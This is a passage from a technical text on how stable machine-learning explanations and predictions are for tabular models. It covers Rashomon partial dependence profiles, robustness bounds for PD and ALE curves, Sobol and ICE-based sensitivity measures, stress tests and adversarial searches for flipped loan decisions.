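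Okoli recommends refitting when a dataset is too small to split into training and test sets, as most datasets with fewer than 2,000 rows probably are. That advice is about estimating average effects reliably. Finding refit instability requires refitting on large datasets too, because the random seed still affects the fitted model.

### Different models with nearly equal accuracy

A refit bootstrap keeps the type of model fixed. A lender might instead have chosen a random forest or a neural network with almost the same accuracy, and those models may disagree more than refits of one model do. Researchers call a group of models with nearly equal accuracy a Rashomon set.

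In *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025) compared PD curves across such sets. For each of 35 regression datasets, they spent at most six minutes training up to 20 models of several types, plus combinations of them, with automated software. They kept the models whose test error was within 5% of the best one and averaged their PD curves into a Rashomon partial dependence profile. To get a confidence interval for the profile, they resampled the models with replacement and averaged again. They measured coverage, the share of points where the best model's curve lies inside the interval.

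Six datasets had only one model in the set. Coverage was below 70% in 15 of the other 29. In a dataset on forest fires, 21 of the 22 models were nearly as accurate as the best one, and coverage was 14%. Across datasets, coverage tended to be lower when a larger share of the models qualified for the set, with a rank correlation of −0.53 (95% confidence interval −0.75 to −0.19).

Low coverage is largely a result of the method. The interval measures uncertainty about the average curve, so it narrows as models are added, even if they disagree as much as before. Suppose 16 models have PD values at some point with a standard deviation of 0.08. The 95% interval for their average is about ±0.04, and if the values follow a bell curve, only about 38% of them lie inside it. Coverage near 40% would then be expected for a best model that is typical of its set.

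With only two or three models, however, resamples often consist of one model repeated, so a 95% interval stretches to the outermost curves and covers nearly everything. All eight datasets with so few models had coverage of at least 96%. The correlation of −0.53 therefore partly reflects the number of models. An analyst who wants to know how much the models disagree should plot their curves individually, or at least show the range between the highest and the lowest.

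*Quantifying Model Uncertainty with AutoML and Rashomon Partial Dependence Profiles* (2026) extends the method to classification and tests it on simulated data, where the correct curve is known. The data came from three formulas, each with three levels of noise. The averaged profile was closer to the correct curve than the best model's profile in all nine regression settings and all nine classification settings. The gain varied widely, with the mean distance falling from 0.218 to 0.105 in one setting but only from 0.111 to 0.109 in another.

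The averaged profile is therefore a better guide to the real relationship, but it does not describe the deployed model. If that model has a sharp jump that the others lack, averaging over ten models shrinks the jump to a tenth of its size. The deployed model's own curve is the right one for checking it, and comparing that curve with the profile helps to show which parts the other models do not share. In a census dataset used to predict high incomes, for example, the best model's curve for age departs from the profile mainly above 60. Some of the disagreement may simply come from worse models, because the best model there had an AUC of 0.926 and a 5% tolerance admits models down to about 0.88.

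### Limits on how far a curve can move

An average curve can change a great deal when the data changes, even if the model stays the same. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts 1 when x₁x₂ is above 0 and 0 otherwise. When x₁ is positive, the partial dependence (PD) value is the share of rows with a positive x₂. This share is 0.75 if x₂ is uniform on [−1, 3] and 0.25 if x₂ is uniform on [−3, 1]. When x₁ is negative, the two values swap. The PD curve for x₁ jumps up by 0.5 at zero with the first dataset and down by 0.5 with the second.

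In the ICE curves, rows with a positive x₂ jump from 0 to 1, and rows with a negative x₂ drop from 1 to 0. Both datasets contain both kinds of row, and the PD curve reverses only because their proportions differ. A bank that draws a PD curve every month could see this kind of reversal because its applicants have changed. Drawing the current model's curve from last month's applicants would show whether the model has changed too.

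Baniecki and colleagues prove a limit on such changes. If no prediction is larger than B in absolute value, then

$$|\mathrm{PD}(v) - \mathrm{PD}'(v)| \le 2B\,d$$

where PD and PD′ are the curves for the old and new data, and d is the total variation distance between the two distributions of the other features. This distance is half the area between the two density curves, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In the example, d is 0.5 and B is 1, so the limit is 1, twice the actual change. For predictions between 0 and 1, the limit can be halved. Subtracting 0.5 from every prediction leaves the difference between the curves unchanged but reduces B to 0.5. The limit is then d itself, which the example reaches exactly.

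The corresponding limit for ALE is

$$|\mathrm{ALE}(v) - \mathrm{ALE}'(v)| \le 2L\,(v - v_{\min})\,d^*$$

Here d* compares the other features only among cases with the same value of the plotted feature, and takes the largest distance found at any value. The limit grows from left to right because ALE adds up its steps. L is the model's Lipschitz constant, so the predictions for two inputs never differ by more than L times the distance between the inputs. Typical neural networks have such a constant, but tree ensembles do not, because their predictions can jump between inputs that are arbitrarily close together. The ALE limit therefore does not apply to tree ensembles, where cliffs are most common. The PD limit does apply to them, since it requires only that predictions be bounded.

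If the data stay fixed and only the model changes, the two models' PD curves can't differ by more than the largest difference between their predictions at any input. A gap of 0.1 between the PD curves of two refits therefore proves that their predictions differ by at least 0.1 on some altered row, though perhaps an unrealistic one. Identical curves don't prove that the models agree, since disagreements can cancel. For ALE, the limit is the largest difference between the models' slopes multiplied by the distance from the left-hand end of the curve. This limit doesn't work for trees either, because their zero slopes would wrongly imply that all tree ensembles have the same ALE curve.

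### Experiments with altered data and models

Baniecki and colleagues tested how far curves move when the data are altered, using neural networks and three datasets with only continuous features. They altered at most two features other than the plotted one, either with random noise or with changes chosen to move the curve as far as possible. The chosen changes could usually alter the curve drastically on a diabetes dataset with 768 patients, but this was often difficult on a simulated dataset. PD curves moved less on average than curves that average the predictions of nearby rows, but they did not test ALE. Since curves can be deliberately distorted, an auditor should control both the data and the model used to draw them.

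In a second experiment, Baniecki and colleagues kept the data fixed and added random noise to the weights of neural networks for six datasets, one layer after another. They repeated this 20 times. The PD curves changed considerably, as they should when a model changes. In many cases the ALE curves changed much less, even where the noise had clearly reduced the model's accuracy. They count this as a failed test. They computed ALE from derivatives, using DALE, so the original method, which uses differences between bin edges, might respond more strongly.

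The result makes it harder to interpret ALE curves that barely change between refits. In Apley's 50 refits, such curves were also correct, but he could check them against a known function. With real data, similar ALE curves might mean that the models make similar predictions near the data, or that the models differ in ways the curves don't show. The analyst can find out which by comparing the refits' predictions for the same rows, which takes one prediction per row for each refit.

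## Sensitivity measures and what they add to the curves

With 500 cases and 28 features, a full set of ICE plots contains 14,000 curves. Sensitivity analysis reduces each curve to a number, such as its largest step or the variance of its values. An analyst can put these numbers in a table with one row per case and one column per feature. The average of a column gives a score for that feature, and the largest number in a row shows whether that case has at least one steep curve. Most published measures rank only features, because engineers developed them to find out which inputs of a slow simulation they could ignore.

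### Elementary effects and derivatives

In 1991, the statistician Max Morris proposed a measure based on elementary effects. An elementary effect is the change in the prediction when one feature increases by a fixed step Δ, divided by the step:

$$\mathrm{EE}_j(x) = \frac{f(x_j + \Delta,\, x_{\setminus j}) - f(x)}{\Delta}$$

This is the slope of the line between two points on the row's ICE curve, starting at the row's own value. An ALE local effect divided by its bin width is the same kind of slope, but it starts at the lower edge of the bin.

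Morris averaged the elementary effects from many starting points. *Computing derivative-based global sensitivity measures using polynomial chaos expansions* (2014) notes that positive and negative effects can cancel in this average, so a later version averages their absolute values. If the features are independent, the signed average corresponds to the average slope of the PD curve. The average of absolute values measures how steep the ICE curves are, whether they rise or fall.

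If the model is smooth and Δ shrinks towards zero, the elementary effect becomes the partial derivative. The derivative-based global sensitivity measure averages its square:

$$\nu_j = \mathrm{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\right)^2\right]$$

Squaring the slopes keeps positive and negative ones from cancelling and gives steep ones more weight. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014) describes the measure as very easy to implement and generally much faster to compute than Sobol indices.

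### Sobol indices

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, describe how much of the variance of the predictions comes from each feature. The first-order index covers a feature's effect on its own, and the total index also includes its interactions:

$$S_j = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{E}[f \mid X_j]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}, \qquad T_j = \frac{\mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid X_{\setminus j})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

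If the features are independent, both indices can be calculated from the curves. E[f | X_j = v] is the height of the PD curve at v, so the first-order index is the variance of the PD curve's values divided by the variance of all predictions. The total index is the variance along each row's ICE curve, averaged over all rows and divided by the same variance of all predictions. An interaction counts towards the total index of every feature involved, so the total indices can add up to more than 1.

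There is a way to estimate the total index without computing whole curves. For each row, the analyst draws a new value of feature j at random from its distribution and leaves the other features alone. If x′ is the altered row,

$$T_j = \frac{\mathrm{E}\big[(f(x) - f(x'))^2\big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

With 10,000 rows and 28 features, this takes 290,000 predictions, which is easy for most models of tabular data but too many for a simulation that runs for an hour. Engineers therefore often use derivatives to get an upper limit on the total index:

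$$T_j \le \frac{C_j\,\nu_j}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

The Poincaré constant C_j depends only on the feature's distribution. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) explains how this makes it possible to screen features with little computation, since a feature with a very low upper bound must have a low total index.

The limit is not always available. According to *Global sensitivity analysis using derivative-based sparse Poincaré chaos expansions* (2021), it holds whatever the distribution of the input. But *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) points out that some common distributions, such as those with heavy tails, do not satisfy the usual inequality. Features such as income often have heavy tails.

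### Each measure on the simulated cliff

The simulated function from Goldstein and colleagues shows how much the choice of measure matters. Without noise, the outcome is 0.2x₁ + 5x₂ if X₃ is zero or more and 0.2x₁ − 5x₂ otherwise. A feature spread evenly between −1 and 1 has a variance of 1/3, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \frac{0.2^2}{3} + \frac{5^2}{3} \approx 0.013 + 8.333 = 8.347$$

The PD curves for X₂ and X₃ are flat, so their first-order indices are zero. Their interaction accounts for 8.333 of the total variance of 8.347 and counts in full toward each feature's total index, which is therefore 0.998.

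| Measure | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order Sobol index | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Mean squared derivative | 0.04 | 25 | 0 |
| Mean elementary effect, Δ = 0.02 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute elementary effect, Δ = 0.02 | 0.2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Mean squared elementary effect, Δ = 0.02 | 0.04 | 25 | 842 |
| Largest absolute elementary effect, Δ = 0.02 | 0.2 | 5 | 500 |

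The squared derivative is 25 for X₂ because its slope is always −5 or 5. For X₃ it is zero everywhere except at the jump, where the derivative does not exist. The inequality above would therefore put the total index of X₃ at no more than 0, but the index is 0.998. The inequality applies only when the derivative accounts for every change in the function. An analyst who used it to screen features would discard X₃, which triggers the cliff, and with a tree ensemble would discard every feature.

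The total index does detect X₃, because redrawing its value often moves it across the jump. However, X₂ gets the same score, even though a tiny change in X₂ cannot shift the outcome by 8, as one in X₃ can. Redrawing can move a feature across its whole range, so the total index does not show whether a small change would be enough to produce a large shift.

A model with jumps therefore needs finite steps, and for input instability the step should be about as large as a plausible change. But few small steps cross the cliff. With Δ = 0.02 and random starting points, about 1% of the moves in X₃ cross zero, so 20 starting points would miss the cliff 82% of the time. With Δ = 0.2, they would miss it only 9% of the time, but a step that large may no longer be a plausible error or change. It is better to keep the realistic step and test every row.

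### Averaging the spread of ICE curves

In December 2025, Palar and colleagues proposed a sensitivity metric that uses ICE curves directly. For each of N rows, they calculate the standard deviation of the K values along the curve. They then take the mean and standard deviation of the results across rows:

$$I_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\mathrm{ICE}_i(v_k) - \overline{\mathrm{ICE}}_i\big)^2}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(I_i - \mu)^2$$

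The mean μ measures a feature's importance in the units of the prediction, and σ measures how much that importance varies between rows. If the curves are parallel, μ equals the standard deviation of the PD curve; otherwise it is usually larger. Palar and colleagues prove for several classes of functions that μ is never smaller, and the triangle inequality for standard deviations shows that this holds for any set of curves.

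Palar and colleagues tested the metric on the simulated function with 10,000 ICE curves. The standard deviation of the PD curve is 0.116 for X₁, 0.003 for X₂ and 0.010 for X₃, which would make X₁ the most important feature. The mean standard deviation of the individual ICE curves is 0.116 for X₁, 2.908 for X₂ and 2.505 for X₃. The spread of these standard deviations, σ, is 1.449 for X₃ because the height of the jump depends on X₂. For X₂, σ is 0 even though half of the curves rise and half fall, because both groups have the same standard deviation. They therefore warn that a σ of zero does not rule out an interaction.

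The metric ranks X₂ above X₃, while their total Sobol indices are nearly identical. Palar and colleagues attribute this to a difference between conditional behaviour and shares of variance, but the two measures are closely related. With independent features,

$$T_j\,\mathrm{Var}(f) = \mu^2 + \sigma^2$$

because the average of the squared values of I_i equals the square of their mean plus their variance. The exact values for X₂ are μ = 2.89 and σ = 0, and those for X₃ are μ = 2.50 and σ = 1.44. Both pairs give 8.33. The total index gives extra weight to features whose effect is large for some rows and small for others, which makes it slightly better than μ for finding instability in a minority of cases.

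Palar and colleagues also calculate the correlation between each ICE curve and the PD curve. The standard deviation of these correlations shows how often the average curve has the wrong shape for a single case. In one test, they had 6,600 simulations of the drag on 510 wing profiles at 13 angles of attack. They fitted a polynomial model to 6,000 simulations and used the other 600 to check its accuracy. Increasing a coefficient that describes the lower surface of the wing raises drag at positive angles and reduces it at lower ones. The correlations for this coefficient have a standard deviation of 0.829, compared with 0.011 for the angle of attack.

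However, correlation doesn't measure the size of the effect. In a test on wind turbine loads, the angle between the wind and the platform had the most variable correlations of the five features but a negligible influence on the load. The correlation is also undefined when the PD curve is flat, so the method can't be used for X₂ or X₃ in the simulated function, the features whose average curves are most misleading.

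The metric assumes independent features, and Palar and colleagues note that it does not cover extreme cases. The models in both engineering tests were polynomials, which have no jumps, so the tests provide little evidence of how well the metric would work on tree ensembles.

### Ranking features with ALE

Sobol indices are harder to interpret when features are correlated. Suppose a linear model gives x₁ a coefficient of 1, and x₁ has a variance of 1. If x₁ has a correlation of ρ with one other feature, the numerator of its total index is 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.9, the numerator is 0.19 because x₁ can vary little once the other feature is fixed, although the model responds to x₁ exactly as it would without the correlation.

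Zhu and Apley consider this a serious flaw. The importance measures they proposed in December 2025 use ALE instead and give x₁ a score of 1 for any correlation. Their main-effect measure is the variance of the ALE curve:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{ALE}_j(x_{ij})^2$$

Opposite local effects still cancel in this measure, so Zhu and Apley add a total measure that keeps them apart. It selects one local effect from each bin and joins them into a path, then repeats this until it has used all the local effects. If Δ_{k,l} is the local effect from bin k on path l, the path's height at x is

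$$\hat g_l(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(x)} \Delta_{k,l}$$

The method shifts every path so that it equals zero at the same point near the middle of the feature's range, then takes the variance over all rows and paths as the total importance. For example, if each bin has local effects of −1, −1, +1 and +1, the method can build two falling paths and two rising ones. These paths have a large variance even though the ALE curve is flat.

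The result depends on how the local effects are joined. The quantile version joins the smallest effect from each bin into one path, the next smallest into another, and so on. The connected version uses a tree to match rows with similar values of the other features, especially features that interact with the plotted one.

Zhu and Apley compared the measures on 10,000 simulated rows with four features. X₁ and X₂ interact, X₂ and X₃ have a correlation of 0.9, and X₄ has no effect. By construction, X₁ and X₂ should have about the same total importance, X₃ should have less and X₄ none. The table also includes permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values between rows and measures how much the model's error increases. All scores are square roots, and the permutation scores are on a different scale from the ALE scores.

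| Feature | Connected ALE, neural network | Connected ALE, random forest | Quantile ALE, random forest | Permutation, neural network | Permutation, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1.633 | 1.685 | 2.171 | 2.306 | 2.292 |
| X₂ | 1.633 | 1.648 | 2.143 | 2.322 | 1.865 |
| X₃ | 1.140 | 1.237 | 1.773 | 1.578 | 2.007 |
| X₄ | 0.021 | 0.041 | 0.213 | 0.031 | 0.154 |

Both models explained about 97% of the variance in cross-validation. Connected ALE ranks the features correctly for both, but permutation importance puts X₃ above X₂ for the forest. Permutation importance shuffles a feature's values, which creates rows far from the data, where the forest predicts badly.

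Quantile ALE gives higher scores for the forest than connected ALE does, even for X₄. Zhu and Apley attribute this to noise in the forest's predictions, because the quantile version collects all the smallest random variations in one path and all the largest in another. The two versions give almost the same scores for the neural network. Zhu and Apley treat the inflation as a fault to correct, but a large gap between the versions could also indicate a jagged response surface, and ICE curves would show whether the surface is jagged.

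A single set of scores can also mislead if the model changes from one refit to the next. In another test, Zhu and Apley trained a neural network 100 times, each time on a new sample of 200 rows with two highly correlated features of roughly equal importance. They compared ALE with Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the features by averaging over the orders in which they can be added. In the refit where the two features' Shapley scores differed most, they were 0.689 and 0.005. The largest gap for ALE was much smaller, but the scores were still 0.202 and 0.379.

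With narrow bins, the total ALE measure ranks X₃ above X₂ for the simulated cliff, and the square roots of their total importance are about 4.1 and 2.9. X₃ ranks higher because each of its paths is flat except for a jump, and shifting the path sets one side to zero, so the whole jump counts on the other side. The ICE-based mean gives the opposite order, and the total Sobol indices are equal. Using a ranking from one measure to decide which curves to skip is therefore risky.

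### Changing several features around one case

The measures so far change one feature at a time, so they can miss predictions that change only when two features move together. For example, the invented ensemble predicts 0.15 for a loan applicant with an income of $3,030 and a debt ratio of 0.39. Changing only the income by $20 or only the debt ratio by 0.02 has no effect. But changing both, to an income of $3,010 and a debt ratio of 0.41, raises the prediction to 0.25.

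Ruiz-España, Arnal and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Machine Learning Predictive Models through Conditional Expectation Methods*, introduced a method for such cases called multivariate conditional expectation (MUCE). It takes a model, one case and a feature of interest, and returns a curve of the highest predictions it finds nearby and another of the lowest. To get the highest predictions, it works as follows:

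1. Set a stability range for each feature. In the experiments this is 5% of a numeric feature's full range on either side of the case.
2. Hold the feature of interest fixed and try a small step up and down in each of the others. Keep the change that raises the prediction most, and repeat this up to five times.
3. Move the feature of interest by one step and search again from the best point so far. Continue to the edge of the stability range, in both directions.

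The search for the lowest predictions is the same with the direction reversed. Two indices summarise the results:

$$\text{stability} = 1 - \big(\max \mathrm{ICE} - \min \mathrm{ICE}\big), \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\,(M_t - m_t)$$

The stability index uses the case's ICE curve within the stability range. M_t and m_t are the highest and lowest predictions found at step t of the feature of interest, and N is the number of steps. Both indices assume that predictions are probabilities between 0 and 1. The uncertainty index measures how much the prediction changes near one case, and is unrelated to how much that prediction would differ between refits of the model.

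Ruiz-España and colleagues tested MUCE on tree ensembles for three datasets, two of them synthetic, with 400 rows each and two or three features. For one case in the two-feature data, stability is 1.00 for the first feature and 0.84 for the second, so the ICE curves give little cause for concern. But MUCE finds that the predicted probability drops sharply if the first feature rises by 0.22 and the second falls by 0.19. The method also reports uncertainty separately for increases and decreases, because the average can hide a difference between them. Here the average is 0.38 for both features, but for the first it is 0.62 when the feature increases and 0.01 when it decreases.

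Before training on the third dataset, which covers housing in California, Ruiz-España and colleagues removed every row with a value below the 5th or above the 95th percentile of any feature, leaving 9,490 of 20,640 rows. They leave MUCE's behaviour where data are sparse to future work, so we learn little from this test about unusual cases, which are often the ones an analyst would worry about. They report indices for individual cases and do not measure how often MUCE finds instability across a dataset.

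The uncertainty scores can also be misleading. For one housing district, the average number of bedrooms has a stability of 1.00 but an uncertainty of 0.87. The experiment let ordered and unordered categories take any of their values, so the search could move the district from the middle income group to the lowest or highest. The uncertainty is 0.86 or 0.87 for most features, but only 0.23 when income is the feature of interest. The high scores therefore seem to come mainly from large changes in income rather than small changes in the district's details.

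The search can miss changes too. In the loan example, suppose the debt ratio moves in steps of 0.005. At an income of $3,010, the first step, to 0.395, doesn't change the prediction, so the search stops before it reaches the threshold at 0.4. Tree ensembles have many flat stretches like this. In one of the published plots, the curve of highest predictions lies below the ICE curve. A complete search could not produce that result, because leaving the other features unchanged is always an option. A small MUCE value therefore doesn't rule out instability, although a large one is evidence of it.

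### Influence is not error

A high sensitivity score shows that a feature influences the predictions, but not whether that influence is correct. Suppose a benefit has an income limit of $2,000, and a model uses only income to predict who qualifies. The total Sobol index of income is 1 whether the model puts the limit at $2,000 or $2,300, but with the higher limit the model is wrong about everyone who earns between those amounts. A low score doesn't show that the model is right either, since a relevant feature scores zero if the model ignores it.

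Zhu and Apley make a similar point about their own measures. They say that an importance measure can at best describe the fitted model accurately, and that a poor model will produce misleading scores. To judge whether a feature's influence is justified, the analyst needs evidence from outside the model, such as the outcomes of similar cases or the rule the model is supposed to follow.

### Small regions disappear in a global score

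Global scores average over all rows, so they can be low even if some predictions are very unstable. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 applicants and the predictions have a variance of 0.04. For 100 of the applicants, the prediction jumps by 0.5 at the median income, and income has no other effect. The variance along each of these 100 ICE curves is 0.0625, and it is zero along the others. The total Sobol index of income is therefore

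$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.0625}{0.04} \approx 0.016$$

An analyst who ignored features with an index below 0.05 would never look at income. Perhaps only two of the 100 applicants earn close enough to the median for a small change to take them across it, and the index doesn't identify them.

For these two people, the useful number is the largest change in their own prediction within a plausible distance of their actual income. Predicting for each applicant at their actual income, and at a plausible amount below and above it, takes 30,000 predictions. Sorting the applicants by the larger of their two changes would put both people near the top. A feature's score could then be the maximum of these changes, or a very high percentile, alongside the usual average. In this example even the 99th percentile would be zero, because only 0.02% of the applicants are affected.

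### Stress inputs

The measures above mostly vary features within their usual ranges. Stress tests go beyond those ranges to check how the model responds to damaged or unusual inputs.

Missing values are a common example. The analyst removes one feature at a time from real rows and runs the rows through the same steps as in normal use, including any that fill in missing values. Suppose the lender replaces a missing income with the average of $4,500. An applicant who earns $2,500 and has a debt ratio of 0.45 gets a prediction of 0.37 if they state their income and 0.15 if they leave it blank. Small changes to the stated income would not reveal this gap. Some tree software instead learns which branch to use for missing values. If the training data had no missing values, they provide no basis for that choice.

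To test out-of-range values, the analyst can enter zero, negative numbers, codes such as −999 and amounts in the wrong unit. A stable prediction on these inputs can be a bad sign because it can hide an error. If someone types an income of $250,000 instead of $2,500, the loan ensemble predicts 0.15, which looks like an ordinary result. A linear model that subtracts 0.02 for every $1,000 of income would subtract 5 from the predicted probability, making the error obvious. The test should record whether the system rejects the input as well as how much the prediction changes.

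To test a shifted distribution, the analyst changes many rows at once. For example, if wages and prices both rise by 5%, nobody is better off, but applicants who earned between $2,857 and $3,000 now earn at least $3,000, and the loan ensemble lowers each of their predictions by at least 0.12. The analyst can simulate this by raising all incomes by 5% and counting how many applicants cross the lender's decision threshold. The analyst can also increase the share of a group, such as students, and measure how the average prediction changes.

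A shift can also break the correlation between features. After the test with four features, Zhu and Apley drew new rows in which all the features were independent. The random forest and an ensemble of boosted trees predicted these rows much less accurately than the neural network, although the three models had been about equally accurate in cross-validation. Zhu and Apley could measure accuracy on the new rows because they knew the true function. With real data, an analyst can see how far the predictions move but usually not whether the new predictions are correct.

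It is best to report each stress test separately, because combining the results into one score would require knowing how often each kind of input will occur, and the training data rarely show this. A lender might go a year without receiving an application with a missing income, then receive thousands in a day after an error on its website.

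## Searching for the inputs that move a prediction most

Curves and sensitivity measures mostly test changes that the analyst chose in advance, such as $20 more income. An adversarial search looks for the worst change itself. It takes a trained model, a real row called the prototype row and a description of the permitted changes, and it returns the altered row whose prediction differs most from the original. If x is the prototype row and P(x) is the set of permitted altered rows, the problem is

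$$\max_{x' \in P(x)} |f(x') - f(x)|$$

An analyst who cares about only one direction of change, such as a lower predicted risk, can drop the absolute value. If a decision depends on a threshold, the search can stop as soon as the prediction crosses it. Most published tests work this way and count how many decisions change.

### Which changes to permit

For a loan application, the permitted set could combine five kinds of limit:

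- a maximum distance, such as $40 of income and 0.02 of debt ratio
- value ranges, since a debt ratio can't be negative
- whole numbers for features such as the number of children
- fixed features, such as age or the credit bureau's records, which the applicant can't alter
- relations between features, such as the rule that open accounts can't outnumber all accounts.

Relations are the hardest to enforce. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) use loan data in which the monthly instalment follows from the amount borrowed L, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

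$$\text{instalment} = \frac{L\,r(1+r)^t}{(1+r)^t - 1}$$

A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of $332.14. If a search raises the loan to $10,500 but doesn't change the instalment, the two values no longer match and the lender's system could reject the record.

The simplest way to handle relations is to ignore them during the search and discard invalid rows afterwards. The alternative is to repair the row after every step, for example by recalculating the instalment. Zeng and colleagues compared the two on a neural network, letting numeric features move by up to a tenth of a standard deviation. The table gives the average number of valid rows with a flipped decision.

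| Method | Loans | Online payments | Simulated card payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard invalid rows afterwards | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Repair after every step | 2,071.0 | 93.7 | 17.0 |
| Repair, with some features fixed | 2,832.3 | 4.3 | 13.0 |

The figure of 3.7 says almost nothing about the model. A search that ignores the instalment formula will hardly ever satisfy it by luck.

On the loan data, about 2,830 decisions flipped whether or not features were fixed. Fixing features appears to increase the number of flips because all the flipped rows then satisfied every relation, compared with 73% otherwise. On the online payments, few flips remained because the fixed features included many that the model relied on.

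The repair also limited how the search could change categories. Each category has its own column, which holds 1 if the category applies and 0 if not. When a column can move by only 0.1, the 1 can fall no lower than 0.9, and the repair restores the original category. The flips on the payment data must therefore come from numeric features.

When nobody has written the relations down, software can look for them in the data. *CaFA* (2025) does this and then adjusts altered rows to satisfy those relations, using a solver for logical constraints where necessary. A relation found this way may hold only by chance, in which case the search would miss changes that real applicants could make.

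### Small changes, large changes and mistakes

If the permitted set of inputs is very wide, the search shows only the range of the model's predictions. Take the loan applicant with an income of $2,990 and a debt ratio of 0.45. If the prediction falls from 0.37 to 0.15 when income rises by $6,000, that shows only that income matters, but the same fall after a rise of $40 is input instability.

It helps to repeat the search with several limits. For this applicant, the largest change in the prediction is zero if income can move by less than $10, 0.12 if it can move by at least $10 but less than $30, and 0.22 if it can move by $30 or more. Djilani and colleagues tested the pre-trained models TabPFNv2 and TabICL and found that doubling the distance limit from 0.5 to 1.0 made little difference on two of three datasets. Most of the decisions that the search could flip had already flipped within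 the smaller limit.

A similar search can produce a counterfactual explanation, which tells people what would have changed the decision about them. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) notes that both can come from the same problem:

$$\underset{x'}{\operatorname{argmin}}\; d(x, x') + \lambda\, d'\big(f(x'),\, y_{\text{des}}\big)$$

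The first term is the distance between the two rows, the second is the distance between the new prediction and the desired one, and λ sets their relative weight. This formula is used to find a small change with a given effect, while the earlier one is used to find a large effect from a limited change.

Freiesleben defines a counterfactual as the closest input that the model classifies differently. An adversarial example must lie within a chosen distance, receive a different classification, and be misclassified. In *What Does Explainable AI Explain?*, Freiesleben (2023) writes that an adversarial example changes the prediction but not the underlying target. For example, telling a rejected loan applicant that a salary €5,000 higher and one loan fewer would have led to approval is a counterfactual explanation. If claiming two extra pets on the form also leads to approval, that is an adversarial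 example, because the applicant is no more creditworthy than before. A perfect classifier would still have counterfactuals, but it would have no adversarial examples because it would never misclassify an input.

In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) dispute this distinction, arguing that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and that explanations differ only because their features mean something to people. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for the two are equivalent. One algorithm can return both, but that doesn't settle whether a particular result is a mistake. A claimant whose income crosses the $2,000 benefit limit from the earlier example should get a different decision, but the search would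 report this correct change the same way it reports an error.

To tell them apart, the analyst needs the correct outcome for the altered row, which usually nobody has observed. Robustness tests instead assume that the original label still applies, which is reasonable for tiny changes but becomes doubtful as the distance limit grows.

The training data can provide a rough check on a flip. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) calls a flip anticipated if the training rows in a small neighbourhood around it have different labels, and unanticipated if they all have the same label. For one published classifier, a search around each of 2,200 test rows found 258 flips, of which 35 were anticipated, 137 were unanticipated, and 86 had no training rows close enough to compare. For another model, 389 of 392 flips were anticipated. Nearby rows can also have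 different labels because of noise, so an anticipated flip isn't necessarily correct.

### A joint change that the curves miss

Suppose two features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a model predicts 1 if both exceed 0.9 and 0 otherwise. For a row at (0.5, 0.5), both ICE curves are flat, because each varies one feature while the other stays at 0.5. Moving both features to 0.95 changes the prediction from 0 to 1.

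That change is large, so it shows only the model's range. But a row at (0.89, 0.89) has the same two flat curves, and raising both features by 0.02 together flips its prediction, an input instability that neither curve can show.

Other rows can reveal the jump. One row in ten has x₂ above 0.9, and in those rows the ICE curve for x₁ jumps at 0.9. The PD and ALE curves for x₁ rise by 0.1 there. But if the jump requires six features to exceed 0.9, the ICE curve for x₁ jumps only in rows where the other five already do, which is one row in 100,000. A dataset of 10,000 rows has about a 10% chance of containing such a row.

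Random sampling has the same difficulty. With two features, the region where the model predicts 1 fills 1% of the space, so 100 random draws have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of landing in it at least once. With six features, the region fills one millionth of the space, and an analyst needs about three million draws for a 95% chance.

Sampling only permitted changes improves the odds of finding the region where every feature exceeds 0.9. If each feature starts at 0.89 and can move by up to 0.02 in either direction, a quarter of its permitted range lies above 0.9. With two features, one draw in 16 lands in the region, so 100 draws almost certainly find it. With six features, one draw in 4,096 does, and 100 draws find it only 2.4% of the time.

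### Using curves to guide the search

A full search from every row can take a lot of computation, and curves help decide where to start. Rows whose ICE curves change sharply near their dots are good prototype rows. The sample should also include some random rows, because a row like (0.89, 0.89) would never rank highly.

ALE local effects help choose which features to vary in the search. If a feature's local effects have a wide spread, the search should vary that feature together with others. In the two-feature example, the local effects of x₁ in a narrow bin around 0.9 have a standard deviation of 0.3.

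The cliffs in the curves show which values to try. Some rows' curves for x₁ jump at 0.9, and other rows' curves for x₂ jump at 0.9. For the input (0.89, 0.89), testing a point just past both cliffs finds the flip with a single prediction. With 28 features and one cliff each, testing both sides of every cliff in every combination would take 268 million predictions, so this search is practical only for a few features at a time.

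Some software already uses ICE curves this way. *counterfactuals* (2023) describes an R package that includes a genetic search called multi-objective counterfactuals (MOC). According to *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025), MOC looks for rows that change the classification, alter few features and stay close to the training data. One option for its starting population measures each feature's importance by the standard deviation of the prototype row's ICE curve. For a row at (0.5, 0.5) in the example, both standard deviations are zero, so its curves don't help guide the search, although curves from other rows would.

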